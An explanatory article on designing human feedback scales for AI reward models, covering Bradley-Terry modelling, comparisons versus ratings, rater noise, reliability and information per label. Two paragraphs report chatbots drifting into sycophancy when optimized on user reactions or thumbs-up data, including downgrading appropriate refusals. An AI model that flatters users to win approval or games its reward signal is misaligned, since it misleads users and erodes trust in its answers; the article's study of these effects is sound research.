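# How finely to grade human feedback on AI behavior

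## Forms of feedback and how a judgement becomes a label

In AI training, human feedback is the record of what people thought of an AI system's behavior, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, how helpful an answer was on a five-point scale, or whether a reply deserved a thumbs-up. Developers use it to steer systems toward qualities that nobody knows how to write as code, such as what makes a summary good or advice tactful. Before collecting feedback, they have to decide how many options to give raters. The minimum is two, surveys often use five or seven, and a slider offers an almost continuous range.

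A finer scale lets people record smaller differences. It also requires distinctions they may not be able to repeat the next day, and the training step often discards the extra detail. The choice of scale therefore depends on four quantities: how small a difference a label can record (its resolution), how consistently raters use the points, how much detail they lose by rounding a judgement to the nearest point, and how much information each label and each minute of a rater's time provides.

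### From labels to a reward model

A language model first learns from existing text, and human feedback usually comes afterwards. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used such feedback to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers compared pairs of summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second neural network that reads a post and a summary and outputs a single number, to give higher numbers to the summaries people preferred. Finally, the summarizing model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the summarizer toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes a simpler way to use the scores, in which the model generates several answers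 to a prompt and is then trained on the one with the highest score.

A reward model is used because people are too slow to judge everything an agent does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots and game-playing agents from comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The reward model scored the rest. The quality of the labels therefore matters a great deal, since any mistake the reward model learns from them carries over to every response it scores.

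Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how scores relate to choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses. Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 1, for which the formula gives 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A 73 times in 100. A difference of 0 gives 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives 88. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total loss.

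The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary (Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero). A label that records only "A" can still help teach the reward model how far apart A and B are, provided there are many labels on similar pairs, because raters disagree more often when the scores are closer. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where a gap in points predicts how often one player beats another.

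The formula fits real choices fairly well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) compared the predicted percentages with crowdworkers' choices. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, and one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

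### One pair of responses, labeled four ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. Response A is "up to a week, if they go into the fridge within two hours of cooking," and Response B is "a good while, trust your nose." There are several ways for a rater (also called an annotator or labeler) to turn an opinion of these two responses into a label, which is one recorded answer.

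An absolute rating scores one response by itself. In Nvidia's dataset *HelpSteer2* (2024), raters score helpfulness from 0 to 4, and each score has a written definition. A 4 means the response is extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request, a 2 means it is partially helpful but misses the overall goal, and a 0 means it is not useful at all. Response A might get a 4 and Response B a 2, and each score is a separate label. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down are also absolute ratings, on a two-point scale.

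In a binary comparison the rater sees both responses and records only which one is better: A.

A graded comparison also records preference strength, which is how much better the rater finds the preferred response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave raters six options: Response 1 is "much better", "better" or "slightly better", and the same three for Response 2. The rater of the egg answers might choose "A is better", the middle strength.

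A rater using a continuous scale drags a slider, either one for each response (A at 88, B at 41) or a single one for the pair that runs from "A far better" to "B far better". The software stores a finite number of positions, often 101, so a slider is in practice a scale with many points.

Papers use these names inconsistently. "Ordinal" is especially easy to misread, because Wang and colleagues use it for absolute ratings, while *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a framework for training reward models, uses it for graded comparisons.

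### Noise and thresholds

All four forms fit one simple picture. The rater reads a response and forms an impression x, which is the response's quality q plus an error:

x = q + error

The error averages zero and has some spread. It represents everything that changes the rater's impression without a change in quality, such as a skipped line, a bad mood or the previous response. The rater then has to express the impression, x, as one of the available points. A threshold is the place on the rater's inner scale where they switch from one point to the next, so a scale with n points has n − 1 thresholds. A five-point scale has four, and a thumbs-up/thumbs-down button has one.

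For example, a five-point scale might have thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If a response has a quality of 0.8 and a rater's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the rater gives the response a 4 about 64% of the time, a 3 about 27% of the time and a 5 about 8% of the time. Over two separate readings, the rater gives the same score only about half the time.

If a yes-or-no question with its threshold at 0 replaces the five-point scale, the same rater says yes to the same response 95% of the time and gives the same answer twice in 90% of cases, which looks like a large gain in consistency. But a clearly better response, of quality 1.6, also gets a yes practically every time. On the five-point scale, it would get a 5 in 58% of readings, against 8% for the weaker response. The position of the thresholds explains both why the yes-or-no answers are more repeatable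 and why they distinguish less between responses.

For comparisons, the rater perceives the difference in quality between two responses, again with an error, and the thresholds determine which label that perceived difference gets. If there is one threshold at zero and the errors follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal), the chance of choosing A is given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding more thresholds produces a graded comparison. With thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, a pair whose true difference is 1 gets "A much better" 27% of the time, "A slightly better" 35%, "about the same" 20%, and one of the two labels favoring B 18%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* builds reward models this way and estimates the thresholds from the labels, so nobody has to guess how large a difference "much better" represents.

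If this picture is right, labels should flip more often when the perceived difference is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a project on chatbots that remember their users, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had said "slightly better". This gap is in the expected direction, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance. Some of the mismatches may also not be reversals, because a second answer of "about the same" counted as a mismatch.

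*Llama 2* provides similar evidence from a much larger dataset. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of the helpfulness test pairs they had marked "significantly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better/unsure", where random guessing would give 50%. Part of that drop could come from the reward model's weakness on close calls, but the paper says raters also agree with each other more on clearly distinct pairs.

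Real raters depart from this picture in a few known ways. They sometimes misclick or stop paying attention, and these errors do not shrink as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however large the difference. Thresholds also differ between people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used two annotation firms. Labels from one clustered around "better" on either side, while labels from the other peaked near zero. The firms may have trained their staff to use the scale differently, but the second firm also handled different and possibly easier prompts, so we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

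A deeper problem is that raters may want different things. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) point out that there may be no single correct answer on subjects such as toxicity or ethics, and they try to predict the spread of opinion instead. A model that assumes each response has one true quality is still the most useful simple model for choosing a scale, but on contested questions it counts some differences of opinion as noise.

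### Reliability and validity

Rater noise is variation in labels that does not come from the quality being judged. It covers both the wobble within one person and the differences in thresholds between people. Reliability is the complementary idea: the share of the variance in judgements that comes from real differences between the items, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any rounding, the model gives

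reliability = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 across the responses and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, reliability is 1 / 1.25, or 0.80. If the same rater scores responses that are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in quality, reliability falls to 0.50. Reliability therefore depends on both the rater and the set of responses. Bai and colleagues expected a similar effect as their models improved, since two good responses tend to have similar scores and are harder to tell apart.

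Validity is a separate matter and means how closely labels track what they are meant to measure. Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward only honest answers, yet the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A rater who never clicks the links will make the same choice again, so a retest would not reveal the mistake. A finer scale would only record the mistaken preference in more detail.

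Feedback buttons in chat products show the problem at scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would give a response a heart emoji, or "Love Reaction". Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the reaction rate among live users. When the researchers optimized a chatbot for the score, users gave 28% more hearts, but the chatbot also became bubblier, and under strong optimization it began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also tended to score appropriate refusals lower, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal.

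OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* lists several changes that may together have contributed, including a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### What projects collect and what they use

Kagrecha and colleagues count between 3 and 19 points on the scales of six well-known AI training projects, and take this as a sign that developers prefer granular feedback, their term for anything finer than yes or no. They count the options raters could choose from, but fewer distinctions often reach the reward model, as the table shows. The schemes marked "historical" trained models that newer ones replaced long ago.

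| Scheme | What the rater answers | Points collected | Points used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (historical) | Which clip is better? | 3, plus "cannot compare" | 3; a tie counts half for each side |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (historical) | How confident are you that A is better? | 9 | 2 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 (historical) | Which response is better, and how strongly? | Several strengths on each side | 2; weakest strength dropped |
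| *Llama 2*, 2023 (historical) | Which response is better, and by how much? | 8 | 8; strength enters the loss as a margin |
| *HelpSteer2*, 2024 | How helpful, correct and so on is this response? | 5 per quality | 5 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, by Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Which response is better, and by how much? | 6, plus "neither response is valid" | 6 in the versions that use strength, otherwise 2 |
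| HelpSteer3-Preference, by Wang and colleagues, 2025 | The same | 6, plus "neither response is valid" | 6 |
| Han and colleagues, 2025 | Heart emoji, or nothing | 2 | 2 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | Which response would you rather get? | 5 | 2; only "much better" kept |

Stiennon and colleagues reduced their nine-point scale to which option the labeler preferred. Bai and colleagues did the same with their scale and also discarded the weakest preferences. Their instructions had told crowdworkers to press a button near the middle when two responses were equally good or bad, so some of the discarded labels were in effect ties.

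The HelpSteer projects lose some labels by averaging. Three to five people judge each pair, and the researchers average the three closest answers and round the result. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs came out at zero, which raters could not choose, and the researchers excluded those pairs from training.

Dropping weak labels can discard most of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 821 usable judgements from 87 people but trained its reward model only on the 291 marked "much better", so nearly two-thirds went unused. Stiennon and colleagues tested a milder version of this and found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping. Their dataset was far larger and about summaries, so the result may not carry over to 821 judgements about personal memories. It does suggest that anyone planning to drop "slightly better" labels should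 first check that doing so helps.

Recent projects use different feedback formats. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), raters had to choose between two research reports, with no ties allowed. At least three raters judged each pair so that a majority vote could settle doubtful cases. *ResponseRank* (2025), which tries to learn preference strength, uses the public dataset MultiPref, whose raters mark a clear preference, a slight preference or a tie. *ResponseRank* excludes the ties, which are 26% of the labels, from both training and testing.

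*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains its social chatbots on feedback from both annotators and users. Trained annotators rank pairs of responses by how engaging they are, and these rankings are used to train a Bradley-Terry reward model. Smaller models predict whether a user will react with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. The annotators' rankings supply the main reward because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the reaction models, the team used only the one for thumbs-up, along with another model that predicts whether the user will keep chatting. It used both only to select good responses for training.

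Unlike a forced choice, a two-point scale of this kind can produce a label when the user gave no judgement. In Han and colleagues' data, about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and all the others counted as 0. Most of those zeros are not judgements, since a user who liked a reply and moved on left the same record as one who hated it.

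## Scoring one response or comparing two

How many points a scale needs depends on whether raters judge each response by itself or compare two side by side, so a designer has to decide that first. A comparison can work with only two points, because each new pair tests a different gap in quality. Absolute ratings usually need more, since two good responses both get a yes on a yes-or-no scale, even if one is better.

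### Why a score does not replace a comparison

Scores seem the safer choice because they can hold more information than a comparison. The slider scores for the two egg answers, 88 for A and 41 for B, show which one the rater prefers and by how much. A binary comparison carries at most 1 bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits.

Under the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, no calculation on a set of data can add information about the thing the data measure. Turning scores into comparisons is such a calculation, so an estimate from the converted comparisons cannot be better than the best estimate from the scores. The theorem does not cover comparisons by a rater who sees A and B together, because the rater is making a new judgement with its own error.

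Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, and each score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the scores then has an error with a standard deviation of 0.71, so A gets the higher score 76% of the time. If a rater who looks at both responses judges the difference with an error of 0.4, they pick A 89% of the time. When a strict rater scores A and a generous one scores B, the difference between their standards also affects the result, whereas one person comparing both responses applies the same standard to each.

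### How noisy are scores and comparisons?

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether direct comparisons are less noisy than scores. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small online jobs. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned either to give a number for each item or to pick the item with the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error, and checked both sets of comparisons against the correct answers. The last two tasks in the table have no correct answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other. The table uses the revised figures from Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*.

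| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
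| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing had a lower error than scoring in six of the seven tasks. The advantage was large for circles and piano notes, but only two to four points in the other four, where some of it could be due to chance. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks. However, the times are for a whole task, and the comparison version showed the same questions in pairs, so they don't measure the time per label.

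Shah and colleagues think the errors differ because people do not compare two things by scoring each one and then subtracting. But comparing does not always help. It had no advantage in the tagline task, and rating a tagline's originality, clarity and relevance is probably closer to rating a chatbot's answer than judging the size of a circle is.

### How much less noise is enough?

A comparison records less than a score, so it needs to be more precise to make up for this. Shah and colleagues worked out how much more precise by looking at the minimax error, which is the error of the best estimation method in the case that is hardest for it. If raters give n scores in total, spread evenly over d items, the expected squared error per item is

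error per item = d × σ² / n

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one score. This is the ordinary rule for averages: each item gets n/d scores, and averaging them divides the variance by that number. With 20 responses, 100 scores and a σ of 0.5, the squared error is 0.05.

For comparisons the error has the same form, except that σ now describes the error in the perceived difference, and there is an extra constant in front. The constant depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Comparing therefore wins when

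constant × (comparison noise)² < (scoring noise)²

Neither n nor d appears in this condition, so once there are enough labels for the result to hold, collecting more will not change which form is better.

The researchers could prove only wide bounds on the constant. Their 2014 upper bound is never below 80, so it guarantees that comparing is more accurate only if scores are at least about nine times as noisy as comparisons. The actual threshold can be much lower. For many items of nearly equal quality, with normally distributed errors and every pair compared equally often, a standard large-sample calculation puts the constant at about 0.79. Comparing is then more accurate for the same number of labels if its noise is less than about 1.13 times the scoring noise. Subtracting two independent scores gives 1.41 times the scoring noise, so a direct comparison has to be roughly 20% less noisy than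 the subtraction. The constant grows when items are far apart in quality, because once nearly everyone picks the same item, further comparisons add little information about the size of the gap.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the items' true values from the labels of five randomly chosen workers, and repeated this 100 times. For piano notes, comparisons gave a smaller squared error than scores (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in both tasks, with rank correlations of 0.51 against 0.30 for notes and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling. The results for city distances favor comparisons even more, but they are hard to trust because the raw scoring error for that task went from 46% in the 2014 paper to 20% in the 2015 one, while the estimates did not change.

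The 2014 paper recommends collecting a few scores and a few comparisons on items with known answers, measuring the noise in each, and then choosing between the two methods.

### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

Chatbot responses can rarely be checked against a known correct answer, so *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) examined whether ratings and comparisons of the same responses lead to the same conclusions. The study used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs, with "equal" as a third option. The researchers combined three people's labels for each item and converted the ratings into comparisons, so a response rated 5 beat one rated 4.

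The converted ratings and the direct comparisons gave different results for 59% of the pairs. In 45% of all pairs, one form produced a tie and the other a winner. In another 14.2%, the two forms produced opposite winners. These were about a third of the pairs where both forms produced a winner.

Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked one person's comparisons against the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agreed about 63% of the time. Labels combined from three people should be steadier than one person's, so if the form of feedback made no difference, we would expect ratings and comparisons to agree somewhat more often than that. The form probably does have an effect, but a much smaller one than the 59% figure suggests.

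The researchers give two reasons for the contradictions. One is that the responses were close in quality. The average gap in ratings was 1.28 points where the forms produced opposite winners and 1.58 where they produced the same winner.

The other reason is that people pay attention to different things when they score one response than when they compare two. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, and neither response contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the longer one, and one of them said it "manages to make a riddle out of it". The people who rated the longer response alone checked it against the instructions and gave it 2, 1 and 2, while the other response got 4, 4 and 5. Ratings don't always reward accuracy, though. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters giving higher scores to denser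 responses but preferring accuracy when they compare.

The form of the question also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both produced by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the picks against a reference model's answers. When they made comparisons, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When they gave ratings, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. A test of two feedback schemes should therefore evaluate both with more than one form of question.

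### The same experts using both forms

Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons in that experiment, so it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the feedback format from the effect of the rater. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts do both. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on every aspect, and compared 612 pairs per genre, about half of all possible pairs, by choosing "A wins", "tie" or "B wins".

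All five experts gave the same answer for 42.4% of pairs, but the same score for only 5.7% of paintings. These figures are not comparable, for two reasons. First, five people answering at random would all agree about 1.2% of the time with three equally likely options, but only 0.16% of the time with five. Second, experts can rank paintings identically and still give them different scores. An expert who gives every painting one point less than a colleague never matches that colleague's scores, even though their rankings are the same.

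A fair comparison needs the same kind of label on both sides. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's scores into wins, ties and losses on the same 612 pairs:

| Agreement among five experts | Direct comparisons | Scores converted to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| At least four agree | 65.6% | 52.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) | 0.373 | 0.306 |

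The gap in unanimous agreement falls from 37 points to 14, with comparisons still ahead. The five-point scale, rather than scoring itself, may explain part of the remaining gap. Two paintings with the same score count as a tie, and experts used the scale very differently. The share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. A finer scale would produce fewer ties but might not improve agreement.

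The order of the work may also have helped the comparisons. The experts scored all the paintings, rested for two days and then compared them, so they already knew the paintings. But Zhao and colleagues also helped the ratings, by showing the experts reference paintings for each score level.

A bigger reservation is the time that comparisons took. The experts spent about 108 hours in total on comparisons and 7 hours on ratings, because each painting appeared in roughly 24 pairs but needed only one round of scoring. The study is good evidence that experts agree more on a comparison than on a pair of scores, but it does not show that an hour spent comparing is worth more than an hour spent scoring.

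Comparisons put the paintings of one genre in order, but they don't show whether the best one is excellent or merely the least bad, or how it compares with paintings in another genre. The researchers gave their large set of comparisons a usable scale by adding anchors, which were three to six paintings per genre and aspect whose scores the experts largely agreed on. When they converted the comparisons to a 1-to-5 scale with two statistical methods, the two sets of scores differed from each other by 0.16 points on average with the anchors and 0.28 without them.

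### What each form suits

Comparisons work better than scores for close calls, where differences are easier to see than to put into numbers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this when practicing lawyers judged AI-written legal work at three quality levels, which the researchers had created by varying the prompts. The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. Their scores from detailed checklists matched it 54.2% of the time, where chance is 50%, and took more than twice as long. Adding up checklist points differs from giving one overall rating, so a simple five-point question might have done better.

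Irrelevant features can tip a close comparison. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added attractive but irrelevant features to responses and had language models judge them. The additions flipped about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of absolute scores. Human raters may be less easily distracted, but a designer who expects a system to pick up crowd-pleasing habits should not rely on comparisons alone.

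Absolute ratings are better when a response has to meet a standard, such as giving a safe dose or following a required format, or when both responses may be bad. In the fill-in-the-blank example, both responses failed the task, but one still won. That label trains a reward model to score the winner higher but doesn't record that both answers were wrong. A binary comparison also can't show how much is at stake in one prompt compared with another.

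Many projects need both relative and absolute judgments, but they don't have to score every response to get them. A designer can go slightly beyond HelpSteer's "neither response is valid" option by asking raters to compare the two responses and to say whether each one is acceptable, yes or no. The comparison captures the fine differences, so the yes-or-no question needs only one threshold, set at the standard that matters for the project.

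## Information lost by rounding, and the limit set by rater noise

A scale with more points records a rater's impression more exactly, including the part that is error. With both rounding and rater noise taken into account, a five-point label carries more than 80% of the information about quality that a slider label does, and a two-point label carries about half. These figures hold at reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the two values in the earlier examples.

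### What rounding costs

Quantization error is the loss from rounding a continuous judgement to one of a few points. Suppose the software divided the slider into five bands, each 20 wide, and replaced each score with the midpoint of its band. The two egg answers' scores of 88 and 41 would become 90 and 50, with errors of 2 and 9. With two equal bands, they would become 75 and 25, with errors of 13 and 16.

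If impressions are equally likely to fall anywhere within a step of width w, the rounding error is equally likely to be anything between −w/2 and w/2. The average of its square is then

quantization error = w² / 12

With five bands of 20, the mean squared error from rounding is 20²/12, or about 33, so the typical error is its square root, 5.8 on the 100-point slider. With ten bands, it is 2.9. Doubling the number of bands cuts the squared error to a quarter, so most of the benefit comes from the first few bands. *Quantization* (Gray and Neuhoff, 1998), a history of the subject, traces this formula to 1898 and describes it as an approximation for narrow steps.

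Rating scales have wide steps, impressions tend to bunch around the average, and the lowest and highest points each cover an open-ended range. *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion* (Max, 1960) works out the best rounding for normally distributed values. In the best scheme, each recorded value is the average of all the impressions in its step, and each threshold lies halfway between two neighboring recorded values. No simple formula satisfies both conditions for three or more points, so Max used a computer to try a first value, calculate the others from it, and repeat until the last one fitted.

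The table gives the share of the variance in impressions that rounding destroys, which Max calls the distortion, D. The thresholds are in standard deviations from the average impression.

| Points | Best thresholds | D, best steps | D, best equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| 7 | ±0.28, ±0.87, ±1.61 | 0.044 | 0.047 |

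On the two-point scale, responses that get a yes average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and those that get a no average 0.80 below it. Treating every yes as +0.80 and every no as −0.80 loses 36% of the variance. A five-point scale recovers most of that, and going from five points to seven recovers less than another 4% of the variance.

Equal steps are almost as good as the best uneven ones, and *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for normally distributed data with a different method. A designer therefore doesn't need to worry much about whether the gap between a 3 and a 4 exactly matches the gap between a 4 and a 5. It matters more that raters use the whole scale. With Max's five-point thresholds, about 30% of responses get the middle point, 24% get each of its neighbors and 11% get each end.

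### What a noisy rater can add

These figures describe how well a label records the rater's impression, including any errors in that impression. Information per label measures how much a label reveals about the quality of the response, in bits. One bit is the information in an always-correct answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely.

Let R be the reliability of the impressions before rounding, as defined earlier. Take a five-point scale and an R of 0.8. The calculation has four steps:

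1. The label keeps 1 − D of the variance in impressions, which is 0.92.
2. Some of any high impression is probably lucky error. If an impression is one unit above average, the best guess is that the response's quality is only R units above average. The label therefore explains R(1 − D) of the variance in quality, or 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.
3. The share it leaves unexplained is 1 − R(1 − D), or 0.264.
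4. For a normally distributed quantity, a label that halves the unexplained variance must carry at least half a bit. This follows from Claude Shannon's work on how many bits it takes to describe something to a given accuracy.

Putting these together gives

information per label ≥ −½ log₂(1 − R(1 − D))

which is 0.96 bits in the example. A continuous label has no rounding, so D is zero and the formula becomes −½ log₂(1 − R), which is exact.

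| Reliability | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.16 |

The figures for scales with points are minimums, but they are close to the true values. A direct calculation for a two-point scale gives 0.28 bits at a reliability of 0.5 and 0.54 bits at 0.8.

Rater noise limits how much information a label can carry, however fine the scale. At a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect slider yields only half a bit per label. A seven-point label from a rater with a reliability of 0.8 carries twice that much. Adding points to the scale also helps more when raters are consistent. Going from two points to five adds 0.17 bits at a reliability of 0.5 and 0.45 bits at 0.8. A project with noisy raters will usually gain more from giving them better instructions or training than from using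 a longer scale.

The number of options on a scale is a poor guide to how much information its labels carry. A score from 0 to 100 can hold 6.7 bits, but at a reliability of 0.8, at most 1.16 of those bits can be about quality. Max's tables show that answers on the best five-point scale take 2.2 bits to record, and more than half of that is noise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which an inattentive rater answers at random and each label takes a full bit to record but contains no information about the responses.

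Since reliability falls when responses are more alike, the two rows of the table could describe the same rater before and after a chatbot improves. The table's figures apply only if the thresholds move closer together to suit the narrower range. If the thresholds stay where they were, most answers get a 4 and the scale effectively has fewer points.

*Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) reports that earlier studies disagreed about the best number of points. Garner (1960) suggested that a scale needs more than 20 points to obtain the maximum information. Green and Rao (1970) found in a numerical simulation that six or seven points were enough and that more added little.

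The formula is consistent with both answers. If the noise stays the same, adding points never reduces the information, so anyone looking for the maximum will always choose a long scale. But the size of the gain depends on how reliable the raters are. Going from 7 points to 20 adds about 0.03 bits at a reliability of 0.5, and about a third of a bit at 0.95, which is more reliable than anyone should expect people judging chatbot answers to be. Green and Rao's answer is therefore more useful for most feedback on AI systems.

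### Where yes-or-no labels fail

A two-point scale's labels are fairly informative about responses near the threshold but almost useless for telling apart responses far above it. The table doesn't show this difference because it averages over all responses.

Fisher information measures how sharply the chances of different labels respond to a small change in quality. The more there is, the fewer labels it takes to estimate quality to a given precision. A continuous label has a Fisher information of 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the rater's error, so a rater with twice the noise has to provide four times as many labels. For a yes-or-no label, the share of this information that survives is

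share kept = φ(d)² / (Φ(d) × (1 − Φ(d)))

Here d is the distance between the response's quality and the threshold, in units of σ. Φ(d) is the chance of a yes, and φ(d) is the height of the normal curve at d, which determines how fast that chance changes with d.

| Distance above the threshold | Chance of a yes | Information kept | Yes-or-no labels needed to match one continuous label |
|---|---|---|---|
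| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1σ | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2σ | 98% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 1.5% | 69 |

At best, a yes-or-no answer loses only about a third of the information, which happens when the rater's threshold is exactly at the response's quality. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that one-bit answers cannot do better, even if each new threshold depends on all the earlier answers. When there are many labels, the best estimate from one-bit answers has at least π/2, or 1.57, times the squared error of the best estimate from the full readings.

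The two responses in the earlier example were 1.6σ and 3.2σ above the threshold, so yes-or-no labels keep 24% of the information about the weaker response and less than 1% about the better one. The five-point scale in that example keeps about 75% and 66%, respectively.

A simple approximation treats rounding as a second source of error, so the total error variance is σ² + w²/12, where σ is the standard deviation of the rater's noise and w is the width of each step. By this approximation, rounding loses about 8% of the information when w = σ and 25% when w = 2σ. *Information and Statistical Efficiency When Quantizing Noisy DC Values* (2018), a paper about electronic measurement, compares the approximation with the exact Fisher information.

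About 95% of impressions fall within a range of four standard deviations. At a reliability of 0.8, this range is about nine times the rater's noise (σ), so a scale with steps of 2σ needs four or five points and one with steps of 1σ needs nine. At a reliability of 0.5, the range is less than six times the noise, so three points are enough for steps of 2σ and six for steps of 1σ.

The approximation is inaccurate when steps are much wider than the noise. With steps of 4σ, a response in the middle of a step gets the same label about 95% of the time, and its labels keep 26% of the information. Labels for a response on a threshold keep 64%.

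The same analysis explains why a two-point scale works better for comparisons than for absolute ratings. A binary comparison has its threshold at zero, where the two responses are equally good. If the software shuffles which response appears as A, the differences are also centered on zero, so the threshold is always in the right place for the set of pairs as a whole. A binary comparison therefore loses little information on close pairs, and the extra thresholds of a graded comparison help most when one response is much better than the other.

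Yes-or-no labels also make it hard to learn how much raters disagree. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) shows that if readings spread out evenly around the threshold, the proportion on each side stays the same. If half of all raters say yes to a borderline joke, every rater may find it mediocre, or half may love it and half may hate it. Predicting the range of opinion requires more than one threshold.

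### How noise reveals the size of a difference

Many binary comparisons can together reveal preference strength, but only if raters make mistakes. If they always picked the better response, A would win 100 times in 100 whether it was slightly or vastly better. With noisy raters, the Bradley-Terry formula, turned around, gives the size of the gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of raters who pick A. If 73 raters in 100 do so, the estimated gap is 1, with a standard error of about 0.23. Large gaps are harder to measure. When the true gap is 4, about 98 raters in 100 pick A, and the standard error rises to about 0.75, because the estimate depends on the two or so raters who disagree.

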